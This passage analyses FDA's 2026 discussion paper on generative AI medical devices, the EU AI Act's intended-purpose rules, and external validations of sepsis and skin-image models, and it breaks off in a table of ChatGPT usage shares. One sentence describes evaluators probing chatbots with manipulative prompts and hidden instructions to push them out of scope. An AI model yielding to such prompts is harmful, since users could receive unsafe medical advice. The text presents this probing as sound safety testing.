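In August 2026, FDA put forward a different idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA says that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

Evaluators have traditionally tested a software device on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA as saying that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Medical schools and licensing bodies have a similar problem, since nobody can test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet. Instead, examiners test knowledge and judgement, supervisors watch the doctor at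 work, and some checks continue afterwards. FDA is considering a version of this for devices, with benchmarks first, then confirmation in clinical conditions, then monitoring.

#### Two axes of risk

How much evidence a product needs would depend on its place on a grid, with one axis for how independently it acts and the other for how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The least independent products give information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. More independent products direct an action, for example by telling a patient to go to hospital. Products that take actions themselves are more independent still, first those supervised by a clinician and then those that act alone.

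Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by an engineering firm that helps companies get devices cleared, reproduces some of FDA's examples. Among products that only give information, one that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries low risk, while one that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries high risk. Among products that act on their own, one that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

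An output's place on the grid depends on its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive reply less directive, a point the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts. A conversation can also move along the axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot might begin with general information and become more directive. For example, a parent might first ask what causes rashes and later ask whether to cancel a doctor's appointment.

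The rash example also shows why the other axis is hard to apply. Wrongly saying that the child needs no doctor tonight does little harm if the child has heat rash, but the child could die if the rash is caused by meningococcal infection. Parents ask the chatbot because they cannot tell which it is. A maker therefore has to consider the dangerous rashes that parents will sometimes photograph, not just typical ones, when placing the function on the grid.

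FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge an answer. The Chamber objects to presuming this. It argues that risk depends on how the output leads to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person checks it first. This is a fair point about a tool that prepares questions for next week's appointment. But when a parent is deciding alone at night, no qualified person checks the output, so the chatbot would rank high on the grid even under the Chamber's own test.

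#### What the tests would cover

The competency approach would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured", not to the underlying model alone. If two companies built skin-rash advisers on the same model, each would have to test its own adviser and could not rely on the model developer's scores.

Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might include in the benchmarks, depending on the product. They range from clinical knowledge and dose calculations to the ability to plan safely over several steps. Three of them bear directly on the intended-use statement:

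- Recognising an emergency and escalating it. Evaluators would measure how long a product takes to do so as a case develops. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, as would falsely reassuring someone who is seriously ill.
- Staying in scope. Evaluators would try to draw the product outside its intended use with manipulative prompts, hidden instructions, emotional pressure and long conversations. Refusing legitimate questions would also count against it.
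- Performing well across subgroups, including people with different demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

Scope tests need both questions that a product should answer and questions that it should decline. A product that declines everything would score 100% on the second set, and only the first would show that it is useless. Long conversations need their own tests too, because a benchmark of single questions measures only the chance of leaving scope in one reply. If that chance were 2% and replies were independent, a chatbot would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of leaving its scope at least once in ten replies.

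Both of these measurements require a written scope, so a list of competencies cannot replace the other kinds of statement. An evaluator needs the permitted functions and the exclusions to know which replies are out of scope, and needs to know who the product is for to run the subgroup tests. For example, "performs equally well across dialects" cannot be tested until the maker has named the intended languages and countries.

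Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking, and FDA lists five methods for it, in order of increasing rigour. Evaluators could run the product on past patients' data, run it alongside real care without showing anyone its outputs, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or carry out a prospective study, which FDA says not every product would need. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These could give quite different pass marks, since a median clinician sometimes disagrees with the panel.

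#### Objections to the competency approach

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it implies that a system has a general, human-like ability. The worry is reasonable. When a doctor passes an exam on heart disease and lung disease, examiners infer something about how the doctor will handle a case that combines them, and long experience with human doctors supports that inference. Evaluators have much less reason to infer this about a language model, which may answer an exam question correctly and then fail when a parent describes the same problem in a misspelt message. Still, the competency approach deliberately samples hard situations, which a list of common tasks may never do.

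Lenz's more basic criticism, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), is that FDA's paper does not explain how to write design inputs for a product whose outputs vary. Design inputs are written requirements for what a product has to do, and device makers normally derive their pass marks from them. Lenz thinks the paper should have explained how to write them before discussing risk and testing. The problem of the intended-use statement therefore remains unsolved.

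Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to other gaps in FDA's paper. FDA does not say which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III. A company could not tell from FDA's paper whether its chatbot needs clearance to answer questions about rashes.

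#### Trading early certainty for later monitoring

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. FDA asks how device makers should detect any updates that the underlying model's developer makes without their involvement.

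Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but its argument about versions still holds. Lenz is more sceptical that FDA will make the trade. FDA has suggested in earlier guidance that later data might fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

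The certainty that monitoring can restore depends on the size and make-up of the sample. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. On a service with a million health conversations a month, that still allows for nearly 10,000 dangerous replies. The result is weaker for children. If 6.8% of the conversations concerned infant and child health, the share Costa-Gomes and colleagues found among questions about symptoms, the sample would include about 20 such conversations. Finding no dangerous advice in those 20 would rule out only rates above roughly 14%. A monitoring plan therefore has to specify which groups will be sampled more heavily. The findings also have to lead to action, since the people who use the product in its first months bear the uncertainty that FDA would have accepted.

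The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing healthcare providers asked FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

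A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance. Covington warns that guidance could take months or years, as it did after FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. The spokesperson also said that FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. That statement seems to conflict with UpDoc's description of its own product, but it is consistent with the clearance documents.

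### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than medicine, and it also relies heavily on what the provider says a system is for. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation.

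An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under existing product law, as when the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the device. The second is through a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A chatbot offered to hospitals for sorting emergency patients would be high-risk, but the same chatbot sold as a general assistant would not become high-risk just because a parent uses it to decide whether to go to hospital.

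The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, so their developers have duties whatever a model's purpose. They must document the model, including the tasks it is meant to perform and its acceptable-use policy, and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks across society or the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. None of these duties requires developers to test a model on the particular people who use a chatbot for a particular task.

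If a downstream company takes a general-purpose system that is not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, the Act treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including using data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom it intends the system to be used.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and warn about it in the instructions. Such misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company whose triage tool is labelled for adults would still have to consider that tired staff will enter a child's details.

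This duty improves on a bare exclusion, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. A chatbot provider that excludes triage from its intended purpose may therefore also avoid the specific duty to plan for people who use the chatbot for triage. The rules on systemic risk could cover some of the resulting harm, though they were written for much larger dangers.

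The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act's 2024 text set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement depended on formal adoption, so a company planning around it should check the Act's current consolidated text.

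### A statement that an evaluator could test

The four kinds of statement work better together than apart. Suppose a company decides that the health mode of its chatbot should handle the parent's question. It could write:

> This health mode gives adults who care for children under five general information about rashes, in English and Spanish, and tells them how soon to seek care. It does not name a diagnosis or recommend prescription medicines. If a description or photograph suggests a serious infection or a severe allergic reaction, it tells the carer to get emergency help.

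An evaluator can turn each sentence into a test. The first test needs questions from carers in both languages, and clinicians to grade the advice on urgency. For the second, the evaluator would press the chatbot for a diagnosis over several messages and check that it still answers permitted questions. The third test needs photographs chosen to include many dangerous rashes, because a random sample of parents' photographs would contain very few.

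The company can then add the misuse it expects. Some carers will ask about a seven-year-old, ask whether leftover antibiotics are safe, or write in Polish. For each case, the company has to decide whether the chatbot should answer, answer with limits or decline, and the evaluator can also check whether the chatbot follows that decision. The company can also commit to revising the statement when use changes. If reviewers find that one conversation in ten is in Polish, the company has to test the chatbot in Polish or tell Polish speakers, in Polish, that it has not done so.

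## What the statement must record: evidence from sepsis and skin-disease models

The draft statement for the rash mode specifies the children's ages and the carers' languages. The company could have specified many other things, such as skin colour, country or how ill the children are, but each addition would make testing more expensive. External validation studies help to show which ones matter, and researchers have run many of them on hospital software that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and on models that judge photographs of skin.

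### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

In 2018 Epic Systems, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

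The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked Epic's figure on 38,455 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63.

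A hospital also has to choose the score at which the software alerts staff. At Michigan this was 6, which produced these results. The study reports the main counts, and the rest are calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that produced an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of cases without sepsis that produced no alert, was 83% (29,775 of 35,903). Nurses and doctors who receive an alert care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

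Even a correct alert is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

### Why the model did worse than Epic reported

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), co-author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh considered Epic's definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

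In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis. The definition that researchers generally use gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. One based on Medicare's quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. The AUC therefore varied by 0.09 although the patients and the model were the same. This difference is large, but smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

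Timing probably accounts for much of the rest. Singh noted that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated sepsis predictions for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They used each patient's highest score but varied which scores counted. In the strictest analysis, they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids or either of two blood tests that they tend to order when they suspect sepsis.

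| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. About 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage hardly changed the probability that a patient had it. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The strictest analysis also leaves the model with less information about each patient, so Kamran and colleagues ran separate checks to account for this.

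All three rows describe the same hospital, so a difference in patients cannot explain why the results differ. Under the most generous rule, the model's score on Michigan's patients was above the range Epic reported. The poor 2021 result can therefore be explained without assuming an unusual patient population.

A model's performance can vary between hospitals with different patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 research letter covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

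Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, does not predict a hospital's result by itself. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for each of the nine hospitals. The two with a prevalence of about 12% had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with the lowest prevalence, 4.0% and 4.8%, both had 0.72. But a hospital with a prevalence of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, while one with 6.5% had 0.60. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of cancer and other illnesses, so a population statement should record all of these factors.

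### How prevalence changes what an alert means

Prevalence also affects the positive predictive value directly, even if the model works equally well everywhere. True alerts come from patients with sepsis, so their share of all patients is sensitivity × prevalence. False alerts come from everyone else, and their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives:

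Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% to three imaginary hospitals with 10,000 patients each.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
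| 6.6% (as at Michigan) | 660 | 218 | 1,588 | 12% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 495 | 1,445 | 26% |

A hospital with a prevalence of 2% would need to assess about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, while a hospital with 15% would need to assess about four. If a vendor reported only the positive predictive value, neither hospital could tell what to expect. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but the nine-hospital study suggests that they often differ. A hospital with 15% prevalence probably has sicker patients, so its calculated positive predictive value of 26% may be too high.

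Sepsis can be much rarer among children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, a 2025 study of two children's emergency departments, found sepsis in 0.34% of 331,061 visits after the departments introduced the software. At that prevalence, Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value below 1%. The children's model was a different product, but it also performed worse than its vendor had reported.

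Even so, the average time until a child with sepsis received a first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes after the alerts began. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. An alert that is often wrong could still plausibly help if it only prompts staff to discuss the patient, as this one did. An alert that automatically started antibiotics would need to be right far more often.

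### Later tests of sepsis models

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. Across three studies of the sepsis model, the average AUC was 0.65. Real differences between sites and studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the results, so a hospital cannot assume the model will achieve an AUC of 0.65 on its own patients.

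At least one of Epic's tools, its deterioration index, did about as well outside the hospitals where Epic tested it. The index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, averaged 0.79 in the review, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. In a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

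Epic released that second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first retrained it on its own past patients. To make the systems comparable, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

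| Health system | Prevalence | AUC | Alert threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites. It still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan and not at Emory, so a threshold from one hospital can't be assumed to work at another.

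MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of alerts was correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less common among its patients. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon (6.4% of patients), and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of the alerts at MetroHealth would have been correct.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC of 0.82 does not measure the model's performance on them, although they are surely among the patients a hospital buys a sepsis model for.

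Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, is the best example of a prediction model that works at a new site without local retraining. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, and they concluded that the model worked well there with little variation.

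Duke had built Sepsis Watch for emergency departments, and Summa Health used it there too. The model therefore made its predictions at the same point in a patient's care, even though the hospitals and patients were different. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an earlier study of the model at Duke, noted that nobody had yet shown how well it would work on other wards.

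AUCs also tend to be high in emergency departments because patients there vary so widely. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 for predictions in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who were not admitted, very few of whom had sepsis. A model can easily assign a lower sepsis risk to someone with a sprained ankle than to someone with pneumonia. When the researchers looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC for a whole encounter fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Readers therefore need to know how many easy cases a study included to interpret a high AUC.

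### Skin models on darker skin and rarer diseases

Skin photographs raise a different problem because the patient's appearance is part of the input. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They grouped patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest skin, to type VI, the darkest. The set has 208 images of types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI.

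To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. They tested three models on separating cancers from harmless lesions. ModelDerm was available online, while DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were built from previously described image collections.

| Model | AUC on original test | AUC on all 656 images | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Common diseases only |
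|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All three models did worse on dark skin. At the thresholds the researchers used, DeepDerm caught 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, and ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%. There were only 48 cancers on dark skin, so ModelDerm's 12% has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 25%, which is still well below its 41% on light skin.

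Skin colour explains only part of the decline, since the models also did far worse on light skin than in their original tests. Rare diseases also contributed, as excluding them raised ModelDerm's AUC from 0.65 to 0.74, still far below its original 0.93. The new images were also harder to classify, because doctors usually biopsy harmless lesions only when they look suspicious. HAM 10000's developers had trained it on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, whereas the Stanford images were ordinary clinical photographs.

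The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a similar fall in an international competition. The best algorithm's accuracy, averaged across diagnoses, dropped from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set meant to resemble clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult.

Dermatologists made some of the same errors. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three of them to judge the photographs without the biopsy results. Their majority view identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. For common diseases the gap was wider, at 93% and 62%. Many developers use dermatologists' opinions of photographs as the correct answers, so if the dermatologists mistake a cancer on dark skin for a harmless lesion, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Such a test could show equal accuracy across skin colours even if the model's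 accuracy differed between them.

Additional training on the Stanford images closed the gap for both models that the researchers could modify. DeepDerm reached an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Training methods meant to make DeepDerm fairer without new images had not reduced the gap. The result is encouraging, but the additional training and the test both used Stanford images, so the improvement may not carry over to another clinic.

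### Current multimodal models

General-purpose models that accept images have the same weakness. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4o was less accurate on melanoma in skin types III to VI than in types I and II. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, early 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 656 Stanford images, asking for the three most likely diagnoses. Each answer scored 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing.

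On cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 points for the lightest skin types and 0.65 for the darkest. ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

ChatGPT's results also show why a report needs to separate cancers from harmless lesions within each skin group. Its score for cancers on dark skin was half its score for cancers on light skin. On harmless lesions, it did better on dark skin, averaging 1.02 points for the darkest skin and 0.78 for the lightest. When both kinds of lesion are combined, the averages are about 0.92 points for light skin and 0.94 for dark, so a table of average scores by skin type would make ChatGPT look fair.

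The models also suggested cancer very often. When the researchers counted any mention of a cancer among the three diagnoses as a warning, Gemini had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 22.9%. Its positive predictive value was 27.1%, but 26.1% of the images showed cancers, so a warning barely raised the probability of cancer. If 1% of the photographs people send showed cancers, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 1%. The counting rule is harsh, because a careful doctor might also list a cancer third to rule it out, though a worried user may not read the list that way.

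Most of these studies concern suspicious lesions, which are very different from a toddler's rash. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) is closer to that case because it covers conditions such as eczema and psoriasis. It reports that SkinGPT-4, a model for skin images, performed worse on darker skin.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three cheaper models with dermatologists on 78 cases, using photographs that members of the public had taken themselves. For each case, the study held back one dermatologist's diagnoses and checked whether these, or a model's, matched those of the other two dermatologists. The held-back dermatologist shared at least one diagnosis with a colleague 74% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model. For both,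 the top diagnosis matched the colleagues' joint first choice only about 29% of the time.

Those figures measure agreement between experts, since nobody had biopsied the patients. They also come from an unusual sample. Dolphin and Knowles started with 716 cases, kept the 318 that all three dermatologists thought clear enough to judge, and then had to drop all but 78 because the public data did not show which dermatologist had made which diagnosis. The remaining cases were harder than those they dropped. Only about 18 of them (23%) came from people who reported having type V or VI skin, which is too few to compare skin colours reliably.

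Rikhye and colleagues found that dermatology models do worse on patients' own photographs mainly because the mix of conditions is different, not because the images are poorer. This may help explain a result in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled earlier studies and found the highest AUCs in specialist clinics and the lowest with smartphones. An evaluator who blurred textbook photographs to imitate a parent's phone would miss the larger problem, because parents photograph different rashes from those in textbooks.

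### Six things to record

The sepsis and skin studies support six fields in a population statement. The right-hand column contains invented entries for the rash mode.

| Field | What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Where the company tested the product, and in which version | "Version 3 of the phone app, in the United States" |
| Case mix | Which conditions the test included, how severe they were and how many were easy | "Twelve common rashes and four dangerous ones; a third of cases mild and typical" |
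| Prevalence | How common the serious outcome is in the test and in actual use | "One in four test cases; about one in 1,000 questions from users" |
| Outcome definition | What counts as a correct answer, and how the evaluator knows | "The child needed hospital treatment within 48 hours, according to medical records" |
| Point of use | When people use the product, and what they already know | "At home, before the carer has spoken to a clinician" |
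| Subgroups | Which groups have separate results, with the number of serious cases in each | "Light, medium and dark skin; English and Spanish; under and over 12 months" |

Which subgroups to include depends on how the product works. A statement for a model that analyses skin photographs should clearly cover skin colour. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from the rate of sepsis in each group. Performance differed more between emergency departments and intensive care. FDA's possible benchmarks for generative AI also cover subgroups, but a company that reported only the usual demographic ones could miss the characteristic that most affects performance.

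### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

The arithmetic of alerts also applies to a chatbot that tells parents to go to hospital. Suppose it gives this advice for 95% of children with a dangerous rash and for 10% of the others. In a test where one case in four is dangerous, 76% of its advice to go to hospital would be correct. If only one in 1,000 actual questions concerned a dangerous rash, the figure would be about 1%. The statement therefore needs to give the prevalence of dangerous rashes both in the test and in actual use, so that nobody reads 76% as a forecast.

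Chatbots can also benefit from what clinicians have already worked out, much as Epic's first model did. A parent might write, "The nurse thinks it's chickenpox. How do I stop the itching?" A chatbot that responds by discussing chickenpox is probably right, but it has not recognised the rash itself. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot can recognise a rash should exclude such questions or report their results separately.

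Easy questions can inflate a chatbot's score, just as emergency patients with sprained ankles can inflate a sepsis model's. If most test questions describe an obvious insect bite, a high score is little evidence of how well the chatbot handles the ambiguous rashes that parents most need help with.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to fixing a problem. A hospital can retrain Epic's newer model on its own patients or move the alert threshold from 14 to 37. A chatbot usually gives advice in words, with no alert threshold to move, and one version may serve parents in dozens of countries with different diseases and health services. But a chatbot can ask for information it lacks, such as whether the child has a fever or whether the rash fades under a pressed glass, whereas Epic's model has to work with whatever is in the record. A test that allows only one photograph and one reply, as Bhagwat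 and colleagues' did, does not measure this ability.

Prevalence and outcomes are also much harder to establish for a chatbot. Michigan's researchers could look up which patients developed sepsis because the hospital had recorded their test results and treatment. A chatbot company usually has only the conversation, so to fill in those fields it would have to ask carers for permission to follow up, or work with clinics that already know the outcomes.

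## Finding out who uses the system and who is affected by it

A company that has to say who its chatbot is for will usually start with its own usage records. These can show what people on particular plans typed, when, and roughly where. They are less reliable for working out users' ages or how many users there are, and they contain very little about the people the answers concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish summaries of their records, so outsiders can see what such records can show.

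### What OpenAI Signals covers

OpenAI Signals is a set of spreadsheets on how people use ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 files in version 3.0, which OpenAI released in October 2026. For each month from July 2024 to September 2026, OpenAI sampled one million messages. Only a language model read the sampled messages. It gave each message one of 23 labels, which the files group into seven topics, and judged whether the message was related to work.

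The sample in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) comes only from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI also removes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their conversations. Parents who photograph their children might refuse more often than other users, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they do.

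OpenAI relies on the ages users declare. It excludes anyone who declared an age under 18 or gave none, but a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it infers gender from first names. The method it published with the first version in February 2026 uses a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it share one gender, which leaves out people whose names are common among both men and women.

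OpenAI publishes a ranking of countries by messages sent per person, leaving out those where it doesn't operate or has too little data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows Japan rising from 43rd to 35th in one quarter and Haiti from 91st to 82nd. The ranking gives only the order, so Haiti could have risen nine places through a large increase in messages per person or a small one.

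The topics are too broad to show how many people ask about health. The parent's question about a rash would fall under practical guidance, along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. If the parent then asked ChatGPT to draft a note to the nursery about the rash, that would probably count as writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides work use much more finely, into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's economists built Signals to study adoption and jobs, so an evaluator with other questions has to use categories chosen for that purpose.

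### How quickly the mix changes

The table gives Rijo's figures for the first and last months of the series, as shares of consumer messages.

| Messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18–24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
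| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
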